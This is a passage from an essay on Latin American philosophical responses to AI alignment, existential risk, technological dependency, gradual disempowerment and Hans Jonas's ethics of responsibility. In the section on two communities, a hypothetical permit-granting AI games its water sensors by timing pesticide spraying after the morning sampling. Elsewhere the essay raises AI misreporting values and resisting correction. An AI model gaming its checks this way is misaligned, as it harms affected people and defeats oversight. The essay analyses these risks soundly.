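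De Oliveira had already raised the political question with Corrêa in *Good AI for the Present of Humanity* (Corrêa and de Oliveira, 2021), a year after their article in *Veritas*. They ask "what about present humanity?" and wonder who will survive to enjoy aligned AI. They say they don't want to belittle alignment research, or to see a misaligned AI turn everything within its reach into paper clips, the field's standard example of a worthless goal. But in their view, a misaligned world is already running today's much weaker AI.

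They criticize priorities but do not dispute the premises of the risk argument. In 2023 they returned to the risk itself and asked whether governments could coordinate against it, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two concerns.

Corrêa and de Oliveira looked for evidence of whose values count in the AI ethics guidelines that companies, governments and other organisations publish. They cite two surveys, one of 84 documents and the other of 22 leading guidelines. No document in either survey was connected with an organisation in South America, Africa or the Middle East. Of the 22 leading guidelines, nine mentioned labour rights and technological unemployment, and only two mentioned the industry's lack of diversity. Corrêa and de Oliveira argue that guidelines reflect the values of the societies that write them, while people at the margins are the first to feel the technology's side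 effects.

The researchers also found, in an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, that a well-known code of ethics had no detectable influence on ethical decisions. If guidelines don't change what developers do, this exclusion looks less important, because adding Brazilians to the committees that write them would not change much either. That is a good reason to ask for law instead, as the researchers do.

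Corrêa and de Oliveira's evidence from the Brazilian police supports the idea that a system can inherit a hierarchy, but less strongly than they suggest. In 2019, 90.5 percent of the people police arrested using facial recognition and video monitoring were black. Corrêa and de Oliveira do not give the share of black people among all those arrested, which a reader would also need to judge the software. They also cite at least 58 cases of false "photographic recognition" in Rio de Janeiro, in which 70 percent of the wrongly accused were black. In Brazil, however, that phrase usually refers to witnesses picking a face from police photographs, so the mistakes may have been entirely human. A system trained on such identifications would still learn the witnesses' errors, as the fourth step of de Oliveira's later argument requires.

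Corrêa and de Oliveira propose an international treaty under which the public would have to approve AI technologies before companies deployed them. Local majorities would decide what counts as a social good. In Brazil, where more than a million people drive for Uber, a majority might well object to driverless cars. International agencies would protect human rights everywhere and could prosecute companies for crimes against humanity, with prison sentences for their owners. Corrêa and de Oliveira admit that majorities sometimes choose "the unthinkable and inhumane", and that nobody has settled how far the agencies' powers should reach.

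They also see that people lack the time and attention to vote on hundreds of technologies. Their tentative solution is "augmented democracy", in which AI systems would learn citizens' preferences and help them take part in many decisions. But an AI that represents voters has to follow their values faithfully, even when it could gain by misreporting them. Their answer to who should choose would thus depend on solving the technical problem they had set aside.

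### Worlds that have already ended

Corrêa and de Oliveira contrast people alive now with people in the future. For many Indigenous peoples of the Americas, the catastrophe began centuries ago. In *Há mundo por vir?* ("Is there a world to come?", 2014), the Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro compare these peoples' ideas about the end of the world with European and North American ones. The book is mainly about climate change, but several pages are about believers in a technological singularity.

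They divide stories about the end into those in which the world goes on without people and those in which people go on without a world. They put the singularity in the second group. As they describe it, computers will overtake the combined capacity of all human brains in about twenty years, biology and technology will merge, and people will be able to copy their minds into new bodies. Nature will no longer limit anyone, because humanity will have absorbed it. Everything will be human, though they imagine a more malicious observer calling it Californian.

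Danowski and Viveiros de Castro mainly criticize Kurzweil's hopeful vision, in which, they note, the superior machine consciousness will remain in the service of human plans. The risk argument starts from the worry that it might not. They also point out that believers in the singularity seem to care little about whether the planet can last until it arrives. This is a fair criticism of a utopian timetable, but it gives no reason to think a dangerous machine is less likely.

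*Is There Any World to Come?* (2015), an English extract from the book, argues that in many Amerindian myths animals were once human, whereas believers in the singularity expect humans, who were once animals, to become machines. In a story told by the Yawanawa of the western Amazon, people existed before anything else did. In the version told by the Aikewara, at the other end of the Amazon, there were also tortoises. Some of the first people then turned into animals, plants, rivers and stars. Jaguars and wild pigs keep a hidden human side and have societies of their own, so what Europeans call the environment is "a society of societies".

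Danowski and Viveiros de Castro do not apply this idea to alignment, but it bears on the phrase "human values", which depends on agreement about who is human. A people that regards wild pigs as another people will want to include more parties in a decision about a forest. Including them would not bring harmony, because in these cosmologies a person who begins to see an animal as human is in danger of becoming its prey, and shamans have to act as diplomats between species. A designer also cannot deduce what a particular village wants from a general account of Amerindian thought. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro warn that the pattern has exceptions and that anthropologists disagree about how widely it holds.

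The Yanomami shaman Davi Kopenawa objects to how white people think about the world, saying that they sleep a lot but dream only of themselves. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro call this perhaps the cruellest and most precise judgment anyone has made of white people. Kopenawa also warns that when the last Yanomami shamans die, the sky will fall and kill everybody, including the white people who dig up the earth for gold.

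Some Indigenous people believe that the end of the world is already under way. In November 2013 a Guarani-Kaiowá prayer leader in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul, where soy and sugar cane have replaced much of her people's land, described the signs to the anthropologist Oiara Bonilla. There had been violent storms, the cocks were crowing at the wrong hours, and she had caught her hens talking like people. She took the hens as the gravest sign, because animals will become human again when the world ends. In most of the myths, one world collapses and another follows, usually with a different humanity in it.

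By Bostrom's definition, neither the destruction of the Guarani-Kaiowá world nor the death of most of the Americas' Indigenous population after 1492 was an existential catastrophe, because humanity as a whole kept its potential. A Guarani-Kaiowá reader could answer that the people who recovered were not the people who were destroyed. This is a strong objection to treating "humanity" as a single party whose gains make up for its losses, but it is no reason to think a misaligned superintelligence is unlikely. If anything, the history illustrates Bostrom's concern, since more powerful people destroyed others' worlds in pursuit of gold, sugar and soy, often without needing to hate them. The Guarani's survival is also no assurance that anyone would survive a superintelligence, since their conquerors needed land and labour and had limited power.

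Danowski and Viveiros de Castro draw a related point from the German philosopher Günther Anders, who objected to calling nuclear war the "suicide" of humanity. He argued that it would be murder, because some people would be killing others. But the bombs would also destroy those who launched them, so humanity would be united in defeat. The same could be true of AI. A few companies build the most capable systems and billions of people have no say, but if the companies lost control, they would be as powerless as everyone else.

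A Spanish edition of the book appeared in Buenos Aires in 2019, but an extract, *Los miedos y los fines… del mundo*, was translated into Spanish from the English version rather than from the Portuguese.

### Artificial wisdom

Other writers hope to change the technology itself. The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui coined the term "cosmotechnics" for the idea that every technology belongs to some view of the cosmos and the moral order, so there could be many kinds of technology instead of one universal kind. *Towards a cosmotechnical AI* (Zerené and Villota, 2025) applies this idea to Latin America. It brings together the region's philosophers and Indigenous cosmologies to question Western, human-centred conceptions of intelligence, and proposes that art could help AI develop towards "artificial wisdom".

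Joana Varon and Lucía Egaña Rojas make the complaint more specific in a diagram published by Coding Rights, a Brazilian feminist organisation. They place mathematics, efficiency, speed and surveillance inside the idea of AI that large companies sell, and intuition, ancestral knowledge, diversity and cooperation outside it.

This is plausible as a description of what companies advertise, but it faces a difficulty as a response to the risk argument, because the Bostrom passage that de Oliveira quotes is itself about wisdom. A machine could know a great deal of ancestral teaching and explain it well without acting on any of it. If "wisdom" means knowledge, artificial wisdom would be no safer than artificial intelligence. If it means knowledge together with good motives, a wise machine would be safe by definition, but its designers would still need a way to give it those motives, which is the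 alignment problem.

The cosmotechnical writers do better on the political question because they widen the range of goals that designers might consider. A cooperative or regenerative system may be worth building even if nobody fears superintelligence.

### Two communities and one system

Indigenous communities and soy farmers in Brazil come into conflict over land. Suppose a single AI system decides on farming permits along a river in Mato Grosso do Sul. A village of 1,000 Guarani-Kaiowá wants clean water and the return of the forest. Upstream, a town of 9,000 people lives off soy and wants to plant and spray more.

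The political question is who chooses the system's goals. Corrêa and de Oliveira would let the local majority choose, within the limits of human rights. If "local" means the whole district, the town outvotes the village nine to one, but if it means the village alone, the villagers can refuse. Someone has to draw that boundary before the vote, and where they draw it may decide the result. De Oliveira's later argument supports starting with the villagers, who have the most to lose and the least influence.

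Suppose both communities do agree that the river comes first, and they set a limit on pesticide in the water. The designers reward the system for every permit it grants while the sensors show readings below that limit. The sensors sample the water in the morning, so the system learns to schedule spraying for the afternoon, and most of the pesticide has washed downstream by the next morning. Everyone affected had a say and the goal was fair, but the system did not follow it. People could correct this once they noticed the dead fish, but perhaps not if the system were far more capable.

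A technical solution to alignment would leave open the political question of whose values an AI system should follow. A system that reliably followed any instructions would poison a river if told to, just as it would protect one. Its reliability would also make it more important who gives the instructions, because people in charge of an unreliable system cannot be sure of getting what they want.

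A decolonial critic can reply that the two questions are not so separate, because the choice of method already favours some values. Suppose the designers score each plan by adding up points for the harvest and for the health of the river. A cautious plan gets 40 for the harvest and 90 for the river, while an expansion plan gets 100 and 10. If the river has 70 percent of the weight and the harvest 30 percent, the cautious plan wins by 75 to 37. But if crop prices rise until each unit of harvest counts four times as much, the expansion plan wins by 127 to 111 with the same weights. As long as the harvest has any weight, a high enough price will produce this result, so the method can't represent the view that the river is not for sale. To represent that view, the designers would need a fixed limit, such as a rule that no plan may let the river's score fall below 80.

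The same objection applies to systems that learn what people want by observing them. One of Corrêa's conditions for alignment is that people leave traces of their preferences in their environment. The townspeople have left many, in fields, roads and sales records. Families who lost their land have left far fewer, because others have since ploughed it. A system that learned from the landscape would infer that the people of the district want soy. Corrêa's advice to add people's stated preferences would help if someone asked the villagers in Guarani and didn't treat their answers as corrections to a model already shaped by the town's data.

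The critic is right about this, so designers cannot leave the political question until after they have chosen a method. But the reply doesn't answer the technical question, because designers who replace the weights with a fixed limit still have to make the system respect that limit when it could do better on its other goals by getting round it.

Both communities have reason to support technical research on corrigibility, since neither wants a system that deceives its sensors or resists correction. But they may disagree about who should have the power to stop the machine. If only the state's department of agriculture can stop it, a perfectly corrigible system could keep poisoning the village's water for as long as the department approved.

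## Technological dependency, general intelligence and loss of control

Technological dependency means relying on technology that others design and control, which reduces a country's power to decide its own course. The agriculture department in the river example could stop its system. A government that rents AI from a foreign company can stop paying for it, but it cannot inspect or retrain the system, or keep it running if the company withdraws it. Such a government loses control to other people, and some critics in the region think that talk of losing control to machines helps to hide this.

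Álvaro Vieira Pinto (1909–1987) gave Brazilian critics much of their vocabulary for the problem. He trained as a doctor and later taught philosophy at ISEB, a state institute in Rio de Janeiro that developed ideas about national development until the military government closed it in 1964. He wrote *O conceito de tecnologia* ("The concept of technology") in the 1970s, when people were marvelling at "cybernetic machines", but it was not published until 2005. In *Inteligência Artificial Geral*, Furtado and Evangelista (2025), communication scholars at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, apply the book's ideas to AGI. They rank Vieira Pinto among Brazil's greatest philosophers, though few Brazilians know his work.

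### Machines as human projects

Vieira Pinto held that human beings use technique to deal with nature and with one another. Every machine embodies somebody's plan for solving a problem and the interests of whoever wanted it solved. He therefore saw no point in asking whether technology is good or bad in itself, a question that both its worshippers and its enemies try to answer. People who speak of "technology" as a thing with its own nature and direction overlook who owns it. In Vieira Pinto's view, this mistake, which Furtado and Evangelista call the ideologisation of technique, helps the owners of advanced machines dominate and plunder most of humanity.

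He also argued that machines cannot think. Thinking, in his view, means forming a project to overcome a difficulty in one's own life, and a machine has no difficulties of its own and does not recognise its output as a solution. He held that there can be no universal machine, because a tool always mediates between people and a class of related tasks. Even machines that reproduced themselves or designed other machines, he wrote, would operate only within the limits their builders had planned. Furtado and Evangelista conclude that AI will not dominate humanity, because it always serves human interests, although only those of its creators.

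This conclusion doesn't follow. A machine can be built for a human purpose and still fail to serve it, as in Corrêa's example of the agent that was meant to run laps. The claim about thinking doesn't support the conclusion either. According to Furtado and Evangelista, Vieira Pinto accepted that a machine could imitate thought efficiently, and the risk argument requires only that a machine imitate planning efficiently.

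The claim about universal machines also overstates what AGI would have to do. AGI would need to perform only most human intellectual tasks, and general-purpose models already handle many of these. If these tasks form one connected class, Vieira Pinto's principle rules out little.

Furtado and Evangelista make a better argument from universality, drawing on the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Engineers test a product against a specification of what it should do and how much error is tolerable. Nobody can write such a specification for a system meant to handle any task in any setting. When Meta announced Galactica, one of its AI tools, it listed some uses and implied others, so outsiders could not know the full range of tasks to test. Furtado and Evangelista conclude that no set of experiments could establish how safe an AGI would be.

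They present this as a reason to reject the AGI project. Bostrom's supporters could readily accept the point, because developers who cannot test a system thoroughly before using it are less likely to discover in time that it has the wrong goal.

### AGI as ideology

The article's larger claim is that talk of AGI works as ideology, whatever the machines turn out to do. The argument goes roughly like this:

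1. The loudest voices on AGI belong to people who are building it. OpenAI announced in February 2023 that its mission was to make sure AGI benefits all of humanity. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects AGI to cure diseases, abolish scarcity and perhaps let people transcend death.
2. The builders also warn that AGI could destroy humanity, and offer themselves as the people to prevent it. OpenAI created a team in 2023 to control a future superintelligence. It proposed to manage the project, never to stop it.
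3. Both the promise and the warning draw attention away from the costs of building AI, which include carbon emissions, mining and badly paid work. Thousands of Brazilians train algorithms and moderate content for an average of less than 600 reais a month.
4. A public that believes AGI is necessary and inevitable will let the companies escape regulation and gather more power.
5. People in dominated societies should therefore reject both the utopia and the apocalypse, and develop technologies of their own that suit their own problems.

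Vieira Pinto's influence is clearest in the last step. He did not want poor countries to refuse machines, and Furtado and Evangelista say they are not technophobes. They cite the Brazilian Academy of Sciences on how AI could help medicine and detect illegal deforestation.

The fourth step has the least support. Furtado and Evangelista point to photographs of Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk in a row at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The photographs show that technology companies are close to political power, but not that predictions about AGI brought them there, since money alone might have done so.

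The second step exposes a gap in the companies' argument. To get from "AGI could destroy humanity" to "we should build it", a company has to add that somebody will build AGI anyway and that the company itself would build it more safely than its rivals. Furtado and Evangelista are right to challenge the assumption that AGI is inevitable, and some of the most alarmed people in the debate challenge it too. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want governments to stop companies from creating a superintelligence.

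But the fifth step is to reject the warning along with the promise, and nothing in the first four steps shows that the warning is false. A vaccine manufacturer profits from fear of an epidemic and may well exaggerate the danger. That is a good reason to discount its chief executive's claims, but only evidence about the virus can show how dangerous it is. Similarly, a critic who has shown that OpenAI benefits from talk of extinction still has to find a fault in one of the premises about goals, power and control. The companies did not invent those premises, since Bostrom published his 2012 paper three years before OpenAI existed.

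Gebru and Torres use the label TESCREAL for the ideologies they find behind the AGI project. Following them, Furtado and Evangelista trace the project's ideal of intelligence to IQ testing and eugenics. That history is a reason to distrust anyone who ranks people by intelligence, but it does not affect whether a machine could plan better than people.

### Ownership and efficiency

In *Inteligencia artificial y modernidad*, published in the journal ethika+ (2026), Francisco Herrera-Jeldres of the University of Chile places AI in a much longer history, starting with instrumental reason, which treats knowledge as a means of control. Francis Bacon equated knowledge with power and wrote an essay on how to run colonies. René Descartes hoped that science would make people masters of nature, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined philosophers settling their disputes by calculation. Meanwhile, colonisers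 took Indigenous peoples' knowledge of farming and medicine, removed it from its setting and turned it into European property.

Herrera-Jeldres argues that language model companies collect what people have written, process it and sell it back to them. This resembles the position of countries that have long exported ore and bought back machinery. Every new conversation gives the companies more material, and ChatGPT alone handles more than 2.6 billion messages a day, by the figure he cites.

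He also borrows from Karl Marx, who wrote that craftsmen use their tools but factory workers serve the machine. Herrera-Jeldres sees the same reversal when a chatbot or a recommendation algorithm guides the people who think they are directing it. In Marx's factory, control belongs to the owner, who sets the pace of work and keeps the profit, rather than to the machines. Marx thought machinery could shorten the working day but that capitalists used it to lengthen the day. Herrera-Jeldres likewise locates the political problem in who owns and controls AI, not in the technology, and he wants to put AI under democratic control.

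Public ownership would change who profits from AI and who chooses its goals, but a public laboratory could make the same training mistakes as a private one and produce a system that did not adopt those goals. Herrera-Jeldres does not address this problem when he writes that language models are already aligned with Western ways of knowing and with the extraction of profit. Like decolonial critics of alignment, he uses "aligned" to describe whose values a system reflects, not how reliably it follows them.

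In *Administración, inteligencia artificial y riesgo existencial*, the Colombian management scholars Pineda-Henao and Londoño-Cardozo criticize business and accept Bostrom's warning. They argue that conventional management makes an AI catastrophe more likely because it puts efficiency and profit above human dignity. Firms competing to build AGI have reasons to spend heavily on making systems more capable and much less on aligning them. The winner might gain an unbeatable advantage or fail to control the system it built.

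Their remedy draws on critical management studies, whose scholars question whom management serves. These scholars could help write regulations and treaties, teach future managers more ethics and social science, and study forms of organisation that do not revolve around productivity. The treaties look more promising than the teaching, because even a manager trained in ethics may lose the market to a less humane competitor by delaying a product for another year of tests.

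Pineda-Henao and Londoño-Cardozo infer the danger from general features of firms and do not examine any AI company. They also wrongly attribute the idea of "maxipok" to the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who they say called man a "maxipok" being in 1914. Maxipok is Bostrom's rule that people should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, and he formed the word from "maximise", "probability" and "OK". They also stretch the term "existential risk" to cover job losses when they write of one "for employability". By the definitions they quote, unemployment is not an existential catastrophe because people can recover from it, although it could be an early stage of one.

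### Does talk of extinction displace present harms?

Furtado and Evangelista write that AGI's promoters "hijacked" the AI agenda. This is a version of the displacement objection, which is that attention to extinction diverts money and concern from the harms AI is already causing. Corrêa and de Oliveira raised a milder version in 2021, when they asked about present humanity but still took the long-term risk seriously.

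In *AI and Latin America*, Chaar López and Gómez-Cruz, who study technology at the University of Texas at Austin and led a programme on Latin America there, make a related complaint about alignment. In their view, people who ask how to align AI take its existence for granted and so avoid asking whether anyone should develop it. This is not true of everyone who works on alignment, since some of them want to halt development. Chaar López and Gómez-Cruz add that treating human beings as sources of profit is a human value too, however deplorable, so a system that did this would already be following human values. This is a sharp reply to companies that promise to align AI with "human values" without saying which.

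The displacement objection is a causal claim, so evidence can count for or against it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis from 2025, breaks the claim into steps, starting with the effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction, such as more hype and investment. For each effect, a critic has to show that it occurred, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it drew effort away from present harms. The argument about investment fails at the second step if a simpler explanation is correct, namely that ChatGPT attracted the investors and the rush of money then made more people worry about extinction. Companies also have selfish reasons to attend to immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

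The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats this as evidence against one concern displacing the other in individuals. It leaves open whether displacement happens in institutions, where funding, expertise and regulators' time are limited.

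The critics mostly have institutions in mind. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented social and environmental harms. Latin American legislatures show little sign of this, since their AI bills deal mainly with present harms and contain almost nothing about loss of control. Research funding is harder to judge because it would require knowing what the funders of work on extinction would otherwise have paid for, which might have been unrelated to AI.

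The two concerns can also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present AI harms can magnify other existential risks. Disinformation that destroys trust in health authorities, for example, hurts people today and would weaken the response to a much worse pandemic. Work on such harms would serve both camps. It would do less for people who care only about extinction or only about harms that stay local, and those two groups may still compete for funding.

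### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no machine rebels. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well at present partly because they cannot run without people. Voters and consumers exert some control deliberately. The need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers also gives ordinary people control, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it.

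Their main example is the economy. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of that output. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, firms would have to replace their employees or lose business to competitors that did. As wages fell, consumers would have less influence over what companies make.

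The state would change in a similar way. Governments that can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing their citizens tend to be less responsive to them, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits might become less responsive too. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated weapons might never refuse. In culture, AI systems would produce more of the news, stories and companionship that shape what people want. Remedies in one area can increase the danger in another. If citizens persuaded the government to support them out of AI revenue, they would depend on it completely while it no longer depended on them.

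Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in where society is going. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet basic needs, perhaps because machines use land and energy more profitably. A permanent loss of either kind could count as an existential catastrophe.

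This argument holds even if every machine is what Vieira Pinto supposed, a human project that serves its owner's interests. Furtado and Evangelista took reassurance from that view, but people in general could still lose their influence if it were true. The argument also gives a reason to consider employment and existential risk together, as Pineda-Henao and Londoño-Cardozo did, because paid work is a large part of the leverage that people would lose.

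The Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account each change reinforces the next and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, sometimes before a technology has arrived. He has a point, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight and making democratic processes faster. But they expect limits on AI mainly to delay disaster, because companies and countries that accept limits fall behind those that don't.

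Uber's arrival in Puerto Rico and Argentina in 2016 gives some support to both sides. Chaar López and Gómez-Cruz recount that taxi drivers organised against the company and that some confrontations with Uber's drivers turned violent. In Puerto Rico, the company still found workers whom years of recession had left in precarious conditions, and it built its business on their habit of *bregar*, or making do. Dependence on a foreign platform grew despite the taxi drivers' resistance.

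### Is disempowerment another name for dependency?

Economists and sociologists developed dependency theory in the 1960s and 1970s to explain how some economies grew by tying others to them in a subordinate position. In 2026 a Brazilian writer on AI safety argued that gradual disempowerment has the same structure as dependency, with AI speeding it up. If so, Latin Americans would not have to choose between worrying about superintelligence and worrying about sovereignty.

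Much of the parallel between technological dependency and loss of control to AI holds. Suppose a finance ministry moves its tax assessments to a foreign AI system because the system is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Ten years later, the officials who knew how to do the work have retired, and the company can raise its price. Nobody set out to weaken the ministry, and each renewal of the contract made sense at the time. Parliament still meets and votes, but it has fewer real options. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which sensible steps become hard to reverse and institutions keep formal powers that have little effect.

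The loss of bargaining power is also similar, and dependency could make it worse. If a government gets 70 of every 100 pesos of revenue from taxes on wages, a strike that stops half of all paid work costs it 35 pesos. If AI then replaces most workers and wage taxes bring in only 10 pesos, a strike on the same scale costs the government 5 pesos and is much easier to ignore. In a country with its own AI industry, taxes on AI profits might make up the missing 60 pesos. In a country that imports AI, much of the profit belongs to foreign companies that may pay their taxes elsewhere. Its citizens would lose bargaining power at the same time as the government ran short of money to support them.

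Technological dependency differs from loss of control to AI in who benefits. Dependency enriches foreign owners and often a local elite that does business with them. Because these beneficiaries are human, a government can bargain with them, sue them or nationalise their property. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between AI concentrating power in a small group of people and power passing to AI systems. In the second case, there might eventually be no human winners. Owning capital may not be enough protection. They give the example of English landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. If a few owners did keep control, dependency would be the better description, and it would be misleading to say that humanity as a whole had lost power.

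In a relationship of dependency, the exploiters also need the people they exploit. AI companies use copper from Chile, lithium from Chile, Bolivia and Argentina, and the labour of data workers in Venezuela. Workers and governments can threaten to withhold what the companies need, even if they seldom get a good price for it. Disempowerment starts when the companies no longer need the workers' labour. The lithium would still be valuable, but that would not help the people who live on top of it.

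These differences affect what a country should do. Vieira Pinto's advice to develop one's own technology is a sensible response to dependency, but if a Brazilian company built the systems that replaced Brazil's workers, tax officials and police, the country would no longer depend on a foreign supplier and its people would be just as redundant. Refusing AI is also risky. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose populations have the least influence. They conclude that limits on AI will work only if countries coordinate. A national AI industry could still help with this, because a government has more bargaining power when it has AI of its own to limit.

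## Duties to future people: longtermism and Hans Jonas

Countries that agreed to limit AI would give up some of its benefits now, mostly to protect people who have not been born. Longtermists justify such a sacrifice by multiplying the number of possible future lives by a small change in the probability of catastrophe. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) justified it by a duty that does not depend on this calculation. Latin American philosophers were reading Jonas before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and several drew on his work when they began to write about AI.

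### A sum over future lives

The longtermist calculation uses expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If a catastrophe would prevent N future people from living, a measure that lowers the catastrophe's probability by p saves N × p lives in expectation.

UMBAU's *Philosophy Against the Present*, a critical essay from a German art and design school, retells an example from Greaves and MacAskill. Greaves and MacAskill assume 10<sup>24</sup> future lives and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen AI research would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe in the coming century by 1 percent of its present level. They conclude that $100 would save a trillion lives. UMBAU gives the present risk as 0.001 percent, but the conclusion follows only if the risk is 0.1 percent. At that level, the $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

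The table keeps that reduction fixed and changes only the number of lives.

| Lives at stake | Assumption | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Expected lives saved by $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Greaves and MacAskill's figure | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 trillion |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | A billion people at a time for a billion years | 100 billion | 10,000 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 8 billion people at a time for a million years | 1 billion | 100 |
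| 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | Only people alive today | 80,000 | 0.008 |

If mosquito nets save one life for every $5,000, then $1 billion spent on them saves 200,000 people from malaria. The nets do more good than AI research if only living people count, and less in every other row. The two are equally good when 20 billion lives are at stake, which is everyone alive plus roughly the next 90 years of births. Someone who cares about people only as far as their great-grandchildren would therefore make the same choice as someone who counts a trillion trillion people, if both trust the figure of one in 100,000.

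Nobody has measured that figure, and the huge populations make it almost irrelevant. With 10<sup>24</sup> lives at stake, the research would beat the nets even if it lowered the risk by only 2 × 10<sup>-19</sup>. No one could distinguish an effect that small from zero or from a small increase in the risk. UMBAU reports Ben Chugg's related objection that people who work on distant risks get no feedback on whether their efforts succeed.

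### Jonas's duty

Jonas, a Jewish student of Heidegger's, left Germany in 1933 and later taught in New York. He published his best-known book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in German in 1979, with nuclear weapons and ecological damage in mind. He argued that ethics from Aristotle to Kant had assumed that the human condition was fixed, that people's actions did not reach far in space or time, and that nature could absorb whatever they did. In his view, modern technology had made all three assumptions false. People can now ruin the lives of others thousands of years later, who have no vote and no way to hold anyone to account.

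Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same maxim does not protect future people. Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, illustrates this with the maxim that there must be economic growth. Everyone alive could follow it without contradiction, even if doing so left their descendants a ruined planet. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on Earth.

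Jonas models this duty on a parent's responsibility for a child, who has done nothing to earn it. Henriques imagines Groucho Marx asking what future generations have ever done for us. For Jonas this is no objection, because the duty does not depend on getting anything back. Jonas first asks his readers to accept the imperative as an axiom and later tries to derive it from a metaphysics of being. Readers who reject the metaphysics can keep the axiom, but they will have little argument to offer someone who does not accept it.

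For Jonas, the duty is that human beings should exist, so it does not grow with their number. The longtermist's result falls by a factor of more than 100 trillion from the top row of the table to the bottom, while Jonas's answer is the same in every row. Jonas also has no reason to regret the people who would never be born if humanity stayed on Earth. Bostrom does, and in a passage that UMBAU quotes, he estimates that each century of delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10<sup>38</sup> lives.

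Jonas thought that people's power to act had outgrown their ability to predict the results. He drew from this a rule "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", which can be applied without knowing how probable the doom is. He called the method behind the rule the heuristics of fear. A heuristic is an aid to discovery, and Jonas believed that people recognise an evil more easily than a good, so they find out what they value by imagining its loss. In his view, they have a duty to work out the remote effects of a new technology, and a second duty to let those effects move them, since people do not naturally feel fear on behalf of strangers in the distant future.

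Expected value reasoning can also favour the bad prognosis. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a draft paper on climate change, describes a homeowner with two advisers. One puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000, and the owner thinks the more optimistic adviser is 60 percent likely to be right. Insurance costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 after a fire. If she trusted only the optimist, the insurance would have an expected value of $50 and she would not buy it. If she weighs both estimates, its expected value is $230 and she should buy it. A premium of $250 would reverse that decision, but no such change would affect Jonas's rule.

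Jonas's rule still requires a judgment about evidence. He limited it to "well-grounded possibilities of disaster", as opposed to fearful fantasies, so someone has to decide which disasters are well grounded. They need a rough sense of what is plausible to do this, but they don't need to estimate a percentage.

### Fear and courage

In Medellín, Restrepo Tamayo's *La teoría de la responsabilidad como imperativo ético* (2011) presented the priority of bad prognoses as a general principle for science and technology. In Brazil, an essay by the French philosopher Gérard Lebrun had given Jonas a reputation for technophobia. Oliveira's *Para uma ethical turn da tecnologia* (2022) rejects the label, arguing that Jonas wanted ethics to restrain the utopian side of technical progress. Quaresma had used Jonas to explain how technologies escape their makers' control, but others asked what Jonas's principle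 would require people to do about AI.

Martínez Barrera (2023), who works in Chile, thinks Hans Jonas's heuristics of fear gives bad advice. In *"Inteligencia artificial". Ontología y ética*, he follows the French philosopher Luc Ferry, who complains that people now fear everything from tobacco and microwaves to Turkey, and that frightened people cannot think. Martínez Barrera would replace the heuristics of fear with courage as Aristotle understood it, including the civic courage to tell the truth in public.

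Ferry's examples are phobias, such as a terror of mice or lifts, which are involuntary. The fear that Jonas recommends is for others, and people have to cultivate it. To mark this difference in Portuguese, Henriques calls Jonas's fear "temor", an active state of mind, and objects to the Brazilian edition's word, "medo", which he associates with paralysis. Aristotle also supports Martínez Barrera less than he seems to. Aristotle's brave man fears the right things to the right degree, and a man who feared nothing, not even earthquakes, would be mad. So an Aristotelian still has to ask whether an AI catastrophe is worth fearing.

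Martínez Barrera doubts it partly because he thinks an artefact can never take the initiative. He gives the example of ChatGPT, which he says answers questions but never asks them. Chatbots now often ask their users questions, and AI agents carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. He could reply that this is not initiative in Aristotle's sense, since people built and started the machines, but a machine that people started can still do harm they did not intend.

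### How much to fear

Jonas's rule becomes unworkable when applied too broadly, as in one of the earliest Latin American attempts to apply it to AI. In *Inteligencia artificial y ética de la responsabilidad* (2018), written from Ecuador for a Colombian journal, Terrones describes Bostrom's intelligence explosion and says it concerns all of humanity, but then applies Jonas to work, human enhancement and war. He treats fear as a first step that should lead to specialised studies and public debate, after which a profession might reject an AI system, introduce it gradually or adopt it completely.

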